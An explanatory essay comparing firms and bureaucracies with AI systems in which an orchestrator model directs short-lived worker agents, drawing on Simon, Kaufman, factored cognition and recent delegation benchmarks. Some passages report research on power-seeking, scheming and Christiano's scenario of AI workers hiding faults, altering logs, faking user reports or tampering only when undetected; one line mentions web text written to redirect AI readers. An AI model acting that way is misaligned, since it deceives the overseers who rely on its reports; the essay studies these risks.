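# Firms and bureaucracies as precedents for far-sighted AI systems made of narrowly tasked agents

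## What the precedent is and what is claimed from it

Firms and government agencies carry out plans that last far longer than the tasks of the people who work on them. For example, a water agency that plans to replace a city's pipes over forty years might hire a surveyor to map the pipes under one street by Friday. The surveyor may never have read the plan and may not care whether it succeeds. She sends in her map and invoice and moves on to another client. The plan still advances because somebody at the agency chose that street, wrote down what the map had to show, and will pass the map to the engineers who need it.

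Developers now build AI systems in a similar way, with one AI model that plans and many others that carry out short tasks and stop. Some writers on AI safety therefore look to human organizations as a precedent. *How Business Solved (?) the Human Alignment Problem* (Calcagni, 2024) describes a company that commissions a webshop. A "product owner" stays with the shop for the long term and decides what it should become. The developers focus on the current task or project, and the company can replace any of them at little cost. Calcagni, an IT consultant writing from experience, adds that some auditors count only about 35% of business projects as a total success, so the precedent includes many failures.

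Economists call the party who delegates work the *principal* and the party who does it the *agent*. The two usually have different interests and information, and *agency loss* is the gap between what principals want and what they get by delegating. AI researchers use "agent" more loosely, for any model that acts in a series of steps, often with software tools. *Member* is a neutral word for any person or AI model that does part of an organization's work.

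### Horizon, episode and myopic agent

A member's *horizon* is how far into the future the member considers consequences when choosing. For this job the surveyor's horizon is Friday, or perhaps a few years if she thinks of her reputation, while the agency's is forty years. Computer scientists often use the word differently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on AI agents that carry out long tasks, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. The organizational precedent concerns the first meaning. The two measures can differ widely, since a program can take ten thousand steps in an afternoon without taking into account any effects beyond that day, and an official can sign a fifty-year lease in one step.

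An *episode* is a bounded stretch of activity over which developers run a model or score its performance, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. A *myopic agent* considers only results within its current episode or task when it chooses what to do. The idea can be stated exactly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from numerical rewards. An ordinary learner maximizes a sum such as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. When γ is 0, only r₀ counts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) uses "myopic" in this strict sense. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a milder version, an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, N.

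Safety researchers hoped that myopic agents would be safer because they would lack a common reason to seek power. Money, computing capacity and access are mostly useful later, and acquiring them usually means giving something up now. An agent with a long horizon therefore has a reason, under a very wide range of goals, to accept a worse result today in exchange for influence tomorrow. Holtman's agent never starts a plan to build up new capabilities if they would be useful only after N steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that myopic agents would also be more likely to give up a given kind of power once they had finished with it.

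Leike and colleagues noted early on that this safety has a drawback. Somebody else must work out which present actions lead to good results later, and the user stays responsible for preventing long-term harm. *MONA* (2025), whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns that division of labour into a training method. An overseer scores each action by where it is likely to lead. Training rewards the agent for the immediate result and the overseer's approval, but never for what its own later actions bring in. *MONA* includes a theorem that the agent has an incentive to control its present state, its immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward, whereas an ordinary learner has an incentive to control all of them. The approval remains a weak point, because the agent can still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

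Short episodes do not guarantee myopic agents. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes what developers call an episode from the "incentivized episode", the period beyond which training does not penalize a model for ignoring consequences. The two can differ in length. Suppose that each day an agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. If the incentivized episode is one day, the agent should take the 1. Krueger and colleagues tested this case with simple learning programs in 2020. As Carlsmith recounts it, one common type of algorithm learned to take the 1, but another, Q-learning, sometimes settled on giving almost 90% of the time, even though its designers had set it to ignore rewards in later episodes.

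Carlsmith also points out that training may produce a goal that extends beyond the episode even when developers have measured the episode correctly. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could learn to pursue gold coins over all time, because both goals may earn the same reward in those ten minutes. Training does penalize a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. Still, a ten-minute task does not by itself make an AI model a myopic agent, just as the surveyor's task does not make her one, since she may have plans of her own.

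### Orchestrators and workers in 2026

The AI counterpart of the water agency has two main parts. An *orchestrator* is the AI model that holds the overall goal, divides it into tasks, assigns them to workers and combines the results. A *worker* is a model instance that receives one bounded task, returns a result and ends. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models delegate, describes this arrangement in detail, using the terms "main agent" and "sub-agent". Only the main agent has the tools to start sub-agents. It can start several at once, in what the paper terms a wave, and launch further waves as results arrive.

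Each sub-agent works in its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, so it does not see everything the main agent has seen. It receives a specialized prompt and a short list of permitted tools, and it returns a summary at the end. The sub-agents in the benchmark are not allowed to declare the whole job finished. For one task, a survey of research papers with a presentation, Ding and colleagues' ideal plan uses nine sub-agents in three waves. Every agent, including the main one, is limited to 100 steps and two hours, so the benchmark measures how well agents delegate, not how well they pursue a distant goal.

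Ding and colleagues report that three leading programming tools, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, all support this arrangement. Chen and colleagues collected 1,547 papers from 2024 to 2026 and tagged 338 of them, more than a fifth, as work on orchestration, the largest group in their classification. That share gives only a rough idea of how common the arrangement is, because it counts papers rather than systems in use. It also depends partly on their search, which included multi-agent orchestration as one of eight topics, and they acknowledge that the collection under-represents unpublished industrial engineering.

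Delegation does not always improve performance. Ding and colleagues compared delegating to sub-agents with using a single agent on 166 tasks, 77 of which they judged a single agent could handle efficiently alone. Delegation generally raised the cost. It made most of the open-source models faster and more successful, but the closed-source ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse and cost more. The gains came where the subtasks could run in parallel or where sub-agents kept bulky material out of the main agent's context.

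Cursor, which makes the coding tool of that name, has run agents on projects closer in scale to a firm's. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which the company published in January 2026, Lin describes hundreds of agents working on one codebase. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start other planners for particular areas. Workers finish their assigned task and do not "worry about the big picture". At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. The system spent close to a week writing a web browser of over a million lines, a project of a kind that Fortune (2026) said could take a human team months. Another run, which converted part of Cursor's own code from one framework to another, lasted more than three weeks.

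These are the company's own reports, and Lin says the three-week conversion still needed careful review. He also says his team first tried to model its systems on distributed computing and organizational design but found that not all of those models worked for agents, which is a reason for caution about the analogy.

### Two inferences from one premise

People draw two conclusions from the precedent. The reassuring one is that a system can do long-term work even if its workers have no long-term aims. Calcagni says the job market has made software developers and testers narrow, replaceable and "myopic", yet their projects still succeed. He would therefore keep these properties in AI workers as deliberate limitations.

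Carlsmith gives the argument a more careful form, using the example of a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. She can recognize a good next step when she sees one, so she asks an AI system for suggestions. The system optimizes only for the reward she gives each suggestion. If it cannot seize control of the reward, its best strategy is to suggest steps that actually lead toward the billion, so it helps her reach a distant goal without having one itself. Carlsmith thinks that much AI safety research could work this way, with people checking papers, short experiments and searches for bugs as they come in. The argument depends on her judgement, because if she cannot tell a good step from a persuasive one, she will get plans that look good and fail.

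The worrying conclusion is that a system can be far-sighted even if its workers are short-sighted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of video recommendation. A recommender may choose only the next video, but if its designers score it by how long people watch over a whole session and repeatedly retrain it on the results, it comes to favour videos that lead to long sessions, taking into account the effect of its later recommendations. The paper tentatively concludes that the effective horizon of such a system may be the longest one in any measure it optimizes. No one has studied how strong the effect is in practice.

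An outer program can lengthen a system's planning horizon more directly by repeatedly prompting a model for the best next step toward a distant goal and passing each step to workers. Carlsmith accepts that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a dangerous long-term optimizer, though he adds that the wrong outer program can make many things dangerous.

Both conclusions assume that an arrangement can have a horizon that its members lack, so anyone who finds the reassuring conclusion convincing for this reason has to take the worrying one seriously too. Engineers already work with a version of this idea. Chen and colleagues sort methods for long tasks by where the system "carries" the horizon: inside one model's context, in the surrounding software that stores summaries and hands work to sub-agents, or in records and skills that persist from one task to the next.

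A human judges every step in Carlsmith's example, whereas another AI model may do most of the judging in an orchestrator system. In that case, the argument that myopic agents are safe covers only the workers, not the orchestrator. Carlsmith considers a broader objection, that any process able to steer toward a goal beyond human reach must contain dangerous long-term reasoning somewhere. He replies that the reasoning in his example serves only short-term reward, so it does not create the usual incentive to gather power. This seems right for his example, but it does not apply to an orchestrator with a lasting goal of its own. There is demand for such systems because, as he says, people want help with aims like a company's profit a year from now.

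### Three questions that the analogy runs together

The argument "Organizations manage it, so AI systems can" might be about whether such a system can be competent over long periods, whether it will serve its principal, or whether outsiders can restrain it. The evidence is different for each question.

The human precedent is strongest on competence, since firms and agencies do finish long projects with short-term labour. The record for AI systems so far consists of runs like Cursor's, which lasted weeks, so nobody has yet been able to observe an AI system pursuing a plan for decades.

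A competent system may still not serve the people it is meant to serve. A firm can run well for years while its managers benefit at the owners' expense, and much of the economics of delegation deals with contracts and monitoring meant to prevent this. AI systems complicate the problem because they can answer to several principals at once, such as a client and a developer. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, use the term *AI organization* for several AI agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal. They found that such groups met the client's business goals better than a single agent did but followed the developer's rules of conduct less closely.

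A system that serves its principal perfectly can still harm everyone else, which is a separate concern for outsiders such as regulators, courts and the people a plan affects. One of Shen and colleagues' test cases is based on Countrywide Financial, a lender that settled claims of discriminatory lending. Increasing a bank's profits was a legitimate aim, but a public authority had to act against the means used to pursue it.

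How far ahead the whole system plans matters most when people try to restrain it. Holtman remarks that myopia in an AI agent would give human opponents a weakness to exploit if it ever came to a fight. They could not count on that weakness in a system that carries out a far-sighted plan through myopic workers.

AI workers also differ from human employees in three ways that may make the analogy fail on any of these questions: operators can copy them, they work very fast, and those built on the same model are nearly alike.

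## How a long-term goal is divided into short tasks

Under the water agency's forty-year plan, the surveyor is told to map one street. Other people have already made most of the decisions that connect the plan to that map. Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel prize in economics and helped found AI research, spent much of his career studying how organizations make such decisions. His account explains how a distant goal can govern a task even though the person doing it never thinks about that goal.

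### Means, ends and premises

In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) starts with the people who do the physical work, such as the mechanic who builds a car and the machine gunner who fights a battle. A major affects the battle only by influencing the gunner, for instance by deciding his position and objective. Simon therefore studies an organization by asking who makes each part of a decision and how that part reaches the person who acts on it.

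The decisions form a chain in which the means chosen at one level becomes the goal of the level below. Suppose the water agency wants the city to have a reliable supply in forty years, and its directors choose to replace the pipes. Replacement then becomes the goal of the engineering department, which decides to start with the pipes in the worst condition. Finding those pipes becomes the goal of a planning team, which decides to survey the city street by street and assigns one street to the surveyor.

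James March and Simon turned this into a procedure in *Organizations* (1958). Planners start with the general goal and find a few broad means of achieving it. They then treat each of these as a new goal and find more detailed means, continuing until everything left is something the organization already knows how to do. An orchestrator that divides a goal for its workers follows much the same procedure, and it also has to know where to stop. It may hand out tasks that are too hard for a worker if it stops too early, or spend more effort writing instructions than the work would take if it continues too long.

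According to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a summary of Simon's theory, people can evaluate an activity only against the goals above it. The surveyor can check her map against the agency's specification, but she cannot use the specification to judge whether surveying streets is a sensible way to plan the replacement. That depends on predictions made higher up, for example that the oldest pipes will fail first. These predictions are the long-term part of the plan. If one is wrong, the plan can fail even if everyone below does good work.

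In practice, the chain from a goal to its tasks is less orderly. Simon describes a recreation department that wants to improve children's health, give them good uses for their leisure and prevent delinquency. Its head may never weigh these aims against one another, but if the department spends most of its effort on athletics for teenage boys, it has in effect given each aim a weight. An orchestrator with a vaguely worded goal also weights the parts of that goal when it decides how many workers to assign to each.

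Simon uses the term *decision premises* for what a member of an organization takes as given when making a choice. They include value premises, about what to aim at, and factual premises, about how the world is. In *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, Simonsen quotes Simon's example of a park foreman who chooses among jobs such as cutting grass, planting and repairing roads. The foreman's value premises are public standards of appearance, cleanliness and usefulness for recreation. His factual premises are budgets, work methods and unit costs. He still makes the decision, but other people have supplied most of its premises.

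An AI worker may depend on such premises even more heavily than the surveyor does. She has done similar jobs before and can telephone the agency, whereas the AI worker often knows nothing about the job except what the orchestrator writes. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering difficult research questions in which the orchestrator must brief each worker as it would a new colleague. The brief describes the subtask, explains why it matters to the larger question, and lists what is already known, what remains uncertain and which approaches have failed. When briefs gave only a simple instruction, workers tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts that the orchestrator had already confirmed.

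Simon's main reason for moving decisions upward is coordination. If ten people build a boat and each follows a private plan, the boat will probably leak. They would do better to share even a mediocre design. He separates *procedural* coordination, which settles who does what and who has authority over whom, from *substantive* coordination, which settles the content of the work. In a car factory, the organization chart is procedural and the engine blueprint is substantive. In an orchestrator system, role descriptions and tool permissions provide procedural coordination, while briefs provide most of the substantive coordination.

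All this works only if members accept decisions that other people have made. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), Simon says that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of its merits. Employees do this only within limits. Simon called the range of orders an employee will follow in this way the *zone of acceptance*, adapting an idea from the telephone executive Chester Barnard. The surveyor will map any street the agency names but will not falsify a map. Within the zone, the agency can decide her tasks after hiring her, without persuading her that the forty-year plan is wise.

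The nearest counterpart for an AI worker is the range of instructions its training has made it willing to follow. Tool permissions restrict what a worker can do but don't affect what it would agree to do. A worker might refuse a request that its permissions allow, or accept one that they prevent it from carrying out.

### The forest rangers

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied these methods in the United States Forest Service, which manages the national forests for timber, grazing, water and recreation. Its horizon is unusually long because trees can take a century to mature. A ranger who supervised planting would be gone long before the harvest. For *The Forest Ranger* (1960), Kaufman visited five of the roughly 800 ranger districts and asked how officers so far from Washington came to carry out a common policy.

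Kaufman found that forest rangers' conduct closely matched the Forest Service's policy, though he saw many reasons why it might not. Rangers lived among ranchers and loggers who wanted things from the forest, they had opinions of their own, and their superiors could not watch them. He traced their compliance to several devices that worked together.

First, the Service made many decisions in advance. Its manual set out, often in great detail, what rangers were allowed, required and forbidden to do. Each district also had plans for particular uses of the land. A timber plan limited how much wood the district could sell over a period, so that the forest could go on producing wood indefinitely. The limit was based on a calculation about the next century, so a ranger who stayed within it in the current year served the distant harvest whether or not he thought about it. Larger timber sales needed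 approval from the ranger's superiors.

The Service also learned what rangers did from their reports, the diaries they kept of their working days, and inspectors' visits to the districts. The same facts appeared in several of these sources, so a ranger could not easily hide a departure from policy for long.

Finally, the Service tried to make rangers want to follow the policy. It hired trained foresters, promoted from within and frequently moved officers between districts. The transfers kept them from becoming too attached to one community, while the Service remained a constant part of their lives. Many came to identify with it and with forestry as a profession, so they willingly did what the manual required. Kaufman worried that this success might make the Service slow to accept new ideas.

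Most of these devices have some counterpart in an orchestrator system, though not always in the instructions for a task.

| Device in the Forest Service | Counterpart in an orchestrator system |
|---|---|
| Manual and district plans | Standing instructions for every worker, plus the brief for the task |
| Approval for large sales | Limits on tools and authority; for example, the sub-agents of Ding and colleagues cannot declare the whole job finished |
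| Reports and diaries | The worker's final report; in the system of Lan and colleagues, the orchestrator sees none of the steps that led to it |
| Inspections | The orchestrator's own checks, such as opening the sources that a report cites |
| Transfers | None in the instructions, though a worker that ends after one task cannot form lasting local ties |
| Professional identification | None in the instructions; the closest equivalent is the model's training |

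Ending an AI worker after each task does only part of what transferring rangers did. It prevents outsiders from influencing the worker gradually over years, but they can still influence it within a single task. For example, a web page might contain text written to redirect any AI model that reads it. Unlike a transferred ranger, the worker also gains no experience of other districts.

Kaufman's rangers also differ from AI workers in how much they knew about the work surrounding each task. A ranger's individual tasks were often short, but he ran a whole district for several years. He knew how grazing affected young trees and which roads a fire crew could use, so he could notice when an instruction did not suit the place. The case shows that people can serve a very distant goal through short tasks when they also know much about the surrounding work. It is weaker evidence that a system can do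 so when its workers see only a brief.

Kaufman also studied whether rangers followed policy, which is a separate question from whether the policy achieved its long-term aim. For decades the Service told rangers to put out fires as quickly as possible. They did, and brush and dead wood built up in many western forests, which made later fires worse. The division of work succeeded in this case, but the policy rested on a false factual premise from the Service's leadership.

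### When parts can be worked on separately

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses a story about two watchmakers to explain the advantage of dividing work. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the subassembly he is putting together.

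Let p be the probability that either man is interrupted while adding a part. The probability that Tempus finishes a watch he has started is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If p is 0.01, he finishes about 44 watches in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but each attempt at an assembly succeeds with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. This estimate undercounts the time Hora spends on successful assemblies, and an exact calculation gives about 2,000 times as long.

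The same arithmetic applies to AI models. A model that takes 1,000 steps, with a 1% chance of a ruinous mistake at each, will almost never finish unless the system can save sound intermediate results. Hora can see whether a subassembly holds together, but an orchestrator may build on a worker's report that looks complete and is wrong.

Hora can also divide his watch wherever he likes, but the parts of most real problems affect one another. Simon calls systems that people can still divide *nearly decomposable*. *The Architecture of Complexity*, Psych Safety's guide to his paper, explains that interactions within each part of such a system are stronger than those between parts, so each part behaves almost independently in the short run.

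Simon's illustration is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions inside each room. If some spots start hot and others cold, the temperature evens out within each room in a few hours, but the rooms may take days to reach the same temperature. Someone who wants to predict one room's temperature over the next hour can ignore the other rooms. A prediction over several days has to include the other rooms, but only their average temperatures.

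This gives a rough test for dividing work. If interactions within a part have strength 1 and those between parts have a much smaller strength ε, people can work on the parts separately for periods much shorter than 1/ε. After that, they need to exchange information, though summaries may be enough. Two surveyors can map two streets in the same week without speaking. Over ten years, the streets compete for the same budget and repair crews, and new pipes in one may change the water pressure in the other. The agency's planners must account for these effects, but they need only totals from each street.

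Workers can safely ignore the weak connections between their tasks this week, but the effects of those connections add up over the years. In a plan that lasts decades, somebody therefore has to keep collecting results and dividing the work again, even if the first division was good.

### Factored cognition and the dispute over it

Some AI safety researchers have asked whether people could divide thinking into very short tasks. *Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve hard problems by breaking them into small pieces of reasoning, which different people or models complete with little knowledge of the whole. Its best-known thought experiment is *HCH* ("humans consulting HCH"), which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed. A person has a short time to answer a question and can pass subquestions to copies of herself, who work under the same limits and can consult further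 copies in turn.

Suppose each copy thinks for fifteen minutes and asks two subquestions, and there are twenty levels below the first person. The tree then contains about 2.1 million copies, which together do about 524,000 hours of thinking, or about sixty years without a break. Christiano hoped that developers could approximate such a tree by training a model to imitate a careful person and letting it call on copies of itself. The system might then solve problems that no one person could, using only steps that a person might take.

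Around 2019, the research non-profit Ought tested a simple form of the idea with people. In one experiment, programmers took turns working on mathematical programming puzzles. Each had five or ten minutes (accounts differ) to read the shared notes, make progress and write down what the next person needed. A participant later told the AI safety researcher John Wentworth that people spent much of their time catching up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually, the participant said, somebody would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn.

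This is evidence against very short handovers, but only weak evidence against HCH. The programmers passed one problem along a line, whereas HCH divides a problem into branches that people can work on separately. The programmers also had little time to develop good ways of writing notes. At least one researcher sympathetic to factored cognition had predicted the failure, arguing that ten minutes is hardly enough to explain half-finished work to someone else, and thought thirty-minute turns would go better.

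Wentworth objects more generally that good interfaces between subtasks are scarce. An interface is where one person's work meets another's, including what they need to tell each other. His example is a business owner who asks a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows which facts the other is missing. Wentworth expects an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than the pair. Businesses have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he thinks they still have no general solution.

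Similarly, in an engineering project, the best answer to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, or to find out that the customer's real requirements differ from the written ones. An engineer notices such possibilities only by knowing about several parts of the project. In Simon's terms, the project is less decomposable than its planners assumed. Ten engineers who constantly explain things to each other may manage well, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would probably fail.

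Wentworth accepts that people can divide some problems, as they do on assembly lines. He argues that developers would need much more than this to rely on factored cognition for hard research. Even if a thousand of a project's subproblems divide neatly, the project fails if one essential subproblem does not and no worker has enough time or context to solve it.

One reply is that firms achieve things no individual could. A defender of dividing up work said that among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, practically all of those worth over $100 million when they were sold or went public had more than 100 employees. Wentworth answers that successful companies hire more people, so their size may be a result of success. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion. He also points out that a hundred people can spend a hundred times as many hours on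 a job as one person. The question for factored cognition is whether a hundred people could do the job if none of them did a large part of the thinking.

Defenders of HCH also reply that the tree does not need to be efficient. It could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking, with some copies trying different approaches and others criticizing them. Wentworth doubts that this would work, because people need context to judge work as well as to do it. Someone who cannot tell a real expert from a convincing fake may also be unable to tell which adviser could make that distinction. A separate dispute is whether copies with shared values would fail in the ways human bureaucracies do.

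Large organizations divide very long projects, but they also employ engineers, managers and rangers who stay for years and understand much more than their current task. Their success seems to show that many members can work on narrow tasks as long as others keep a broad view. It gives little reason to think that an organization could succeed if every member had only fifteen minutes. Orchestrator systems are closer to firms than to HCH in this respect, because one model keeps track of the whole job.

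### Experiments on AI delegation

Recent experiments measure how well AI models divide work, though on questions and office tasks rather than on plans that last for years. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements: a single agent, a flat group of agents working as equals, and a hierarchy modelled on a company. At the first level of the hierarchy, agents with titles such as chief executive choose how to approach a question and which skills it needs. A second level drafts and reviews an answer, and a third puts it into its final form. The flat group has largely the same roles, but all its agents share one discussion.

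The researchers ran each arrangement with three models on three tests. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several paragraphs, MuSR has questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer. The MuSR scores below are the percentage of correct answers. The scores for the other two tests measure the overlap between the words of the answer and a reference answer, also as a percentage.

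| Test | Model | Single agent | Flat group | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
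| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |

The hierarchy beat the single agent in all nine comparisons and the flat group in seven. It also used 46% to 79% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than the flat group. This fits Simon's argument that a hierarchy saves communication because its members do not all have to follow the same discussion. However, the hierarchy used four to twenty-two times as many tokens as the single agent.

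The large gains over a single agent are harder to interpret. On the SQuAD questions that had no answer, the single agents always gave one anyway, while the hierarchy in its standard setting declined to answer 19% to 37% of the time. Part of its advantage there may come from extra checking rather than dividing the work. The single-agent scores on MuSR also look suspiciously low. The test is usually multiple choice, and random guessing gets about a third right, so scores of 10% and 29% suggest that some agents failed to answer in the expected form.

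Ding and colleagues tested more directly whether models delegate when appropriate. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in 93.5% of the tasks where their annotators considered sub-agents unnecessary, while MiniMax-M3 failed to delegate in about 80% of the tasks where the annotators thought sub-agents would help. GLM-5.3's choice of subtasks matched the annotators' plans best, but it scored only 51% on a measure that penalizes both missing and superfluous subtasks.

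Kimi K3 delegated sparingly and missed half of the useful opportunities to delegate, but it was the only model whose success, speed and cost all improved compared with working alone. So how closely a model matches the annotators' plans is an imperfect measure of how well it delegates.

Ding and colleagues also gave one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the annotators' ideal plan for each task, which comes close to testing how it would perform if the work were already well divided. On the tasks where it delegated, the model succeeded about as often as a single agent did. When it succeeded, it needed about 13% fewer sequential steps but, judging by its reported cost score, spent roughly three times as much. For these tasks, then, good division made the work somewhat faster but added almost no ability. The result might differ for jobs too large for a single agent's context window.

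Lan and colleagues tested such a case with DeepSeek V3.2 on a sample of 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose answers are very hard to find on the web. The model scored 47.7% with ordinary research tools. Adding a tool for calling sub-agents, with only a technical description of how to use it, raised the score to 50.0%, a difference of about five questions that could easily be chance. With full instructions on when to delegate, how to write briefs and how to report sources, the model scored 57.7%. This suggests that models benefit more from guidance on delegation than from merely being able to delegate, though the experiment does not show which instruction mattered most.

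Guidance was not enough for Tongyi DeepResearch, a smaller model that never called a sub-agent even with the full instructions. Lan and colleagues then trained it on records of successful delegation, and its score on the complete test rose from 43.4% to 68.1%. Some of this improvement had little to do with dividing work among agents, apparently because the training also taught the model to organize its own work. Without the sub-agent tool, the trained model still scored 52.0% on the 200-question sample, against 43.5% for the original.

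The trained system has only one layer of workers, because workers cannot call workers of their own. They gather evidence or test particular hypotheses, while the orchestrator alone decides which hypothesis to pursue, which of two conflicting reports to believe and when to stop. On BrowseComp, over 70% of the orchestrator's actions are calls to workers, and when it uses other tools itself, it often opens the sources that workers have cited. It delegates most of the searching but very little of the judgement, whereas HCH would divide both.

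## Where an organization's long-term aim is held

In the research system that Lan and colleagues trained, only the orchestrator keeps track of the whole question, so anyone who wants to know the system's aim can look there. The aim of a human organization is often harder to find. The water agency's forty-year aim might exist mainly in its director's head, or in plans and procedures that outlast every director. An organization can also move steadily in a direction that none of its members chose, either because of how it combines their decisions or because organizations that went another way have closed. Where an owner or regulator has to look to find or change the aim therefore differs from case to case.

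### Leaders who plan

In the most familiar arrangement, a leader with a long horizon directs members with shorter ones. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) separates these roles by when other people can judge the work. A software developer, an architect or an artist delivers a product that others can evaluate on its own merits. The head of a company or a country chooses a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until the organization has carried it out. Bridge design counts as short-term work, even though a bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it.

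The distinction is not always this clear, because scientists and engineers sometimes need strategies too. One reader of the essay objected that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to have their greatest advantage in work that people can evaluate quickly. They argue that skill at processing information helps less as the time horizon grows. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a rule of thumb over a few days, but its lead shrinks to nothing as the forecast lengthens. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people react unpredictably to one another.

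They also argue that long strategies are hard to train. If a model receives a reward only after many steps, any of which may lead to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, as Tempus's chance of finishing a watch did. A company can't go back to an earlier position and try another move the way a chess program can.

Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a firm. An AI adviser suggests a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it will improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive pursues a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm keeps following it, so the firm's owners have to trust it blindly. They see little evidence that such strategies work in an unpredictable world. A firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers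 should therefore be able to compete with a firm run entirely by AI, and people can keep the strategic role.

Barak and Edelman take part of their evidence from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who went on to lead firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. They infer that leadership depends less on the kind of ability AI excels at. Paul Christiano, who proposed HCH, replied that almost nothing follows from these figures, because executives also need experience and abilities that the tests do not measure, and firms choose them imperfectly. He thought the executives' high pay might even suggest that a leader's ability matters a great deal.

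Requiring advisers to explain their advice can also lead an organization to reject good advice. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake but that proved nearly decisive. A team that played only moves it could justify in advance would have rejected it. The example does not refute Barak and Edelman, because Go has fixed rules and no surprises from outside the board.

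Christiano accepted that narrow systems with short-term tasks could postpone the worst problems, but his main disagreement was that he doubted employers would keep AI workers' horizons short. Suppose a business trains an AI worker to write code. The business can have people read the code and the worker's reasons for it, or it can run the code and score the results, such as what users report in the first hour. Running the code usually reveals more, but training on those results also rewards a worker for hiding faults, altering logs or faking users' reports.

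Some time later the business notices that its customers are not coming back. It finds the tampering, labels those cases as bad and trains on them. This may produce a worker that leaves the measurements alone, or one that tampers only when nobody will find out later. The second kind of worker has to consider consequences far beyond its task, so the business would have lengthened its horizon while only wanting good code. This could happen even if no single model changed its aims. If 95 models out of 100 have short horizons and tamper whenever it helps them, and the other five have long horizons and behave well for now, removing the tamperers leaves only the models with long horizons.

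Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept building AI in roughly the same way. One critic answered that businesses would bear much of the cost themselves, as they do with dishonest employees or shoddy accounts, and would take the problem seriously. Christiano agreed that they would probably adopt a cheap technical solution if one existed. If none did, he expected competition to favour businesses that just trained away each failure they found.

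Oversight is fairly simple when a leader, such as an orchestrator agent, holds the aim. An inspector can examine the orchestrator's instructions and plans, and an operator can redirect the system by changing the orchestrator. Christiano's argument is a reason for the inspector not to assume that workers who started out myopic still are.

### Rules, files and routines

A forty-year plan will outlast several leaders. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber described how an organization can carry on without any particular person. In a modern bureaucracy, each office has a fixed area of responsibility and a place in a hierarchy. Trained officials apply general rules that a newcomer can learn, and they record their decisions in files that belong to the office. An official who takes over a half-finished case can read what her predecessor did and apply the same rules to the rest.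 She also has a career to protect, and a pension, which is deferred pay.

Such rules can contain a long-term aim that the people following them no longer think about. Suppose the water agency's first director worked out that the pipes would last about forty years and ordered the engineers to replace 2.5% of them each year. Thirty years later, an engineer may meet the quota only because it is the rule, as Kaufman's rangers kept to their timber limits. The agency will still replace every pipe in forty years. But if new pipes last eighty years and nobody remembers the reason for the figure, the agency will keep replacing pipes twice as fast as it needs to.

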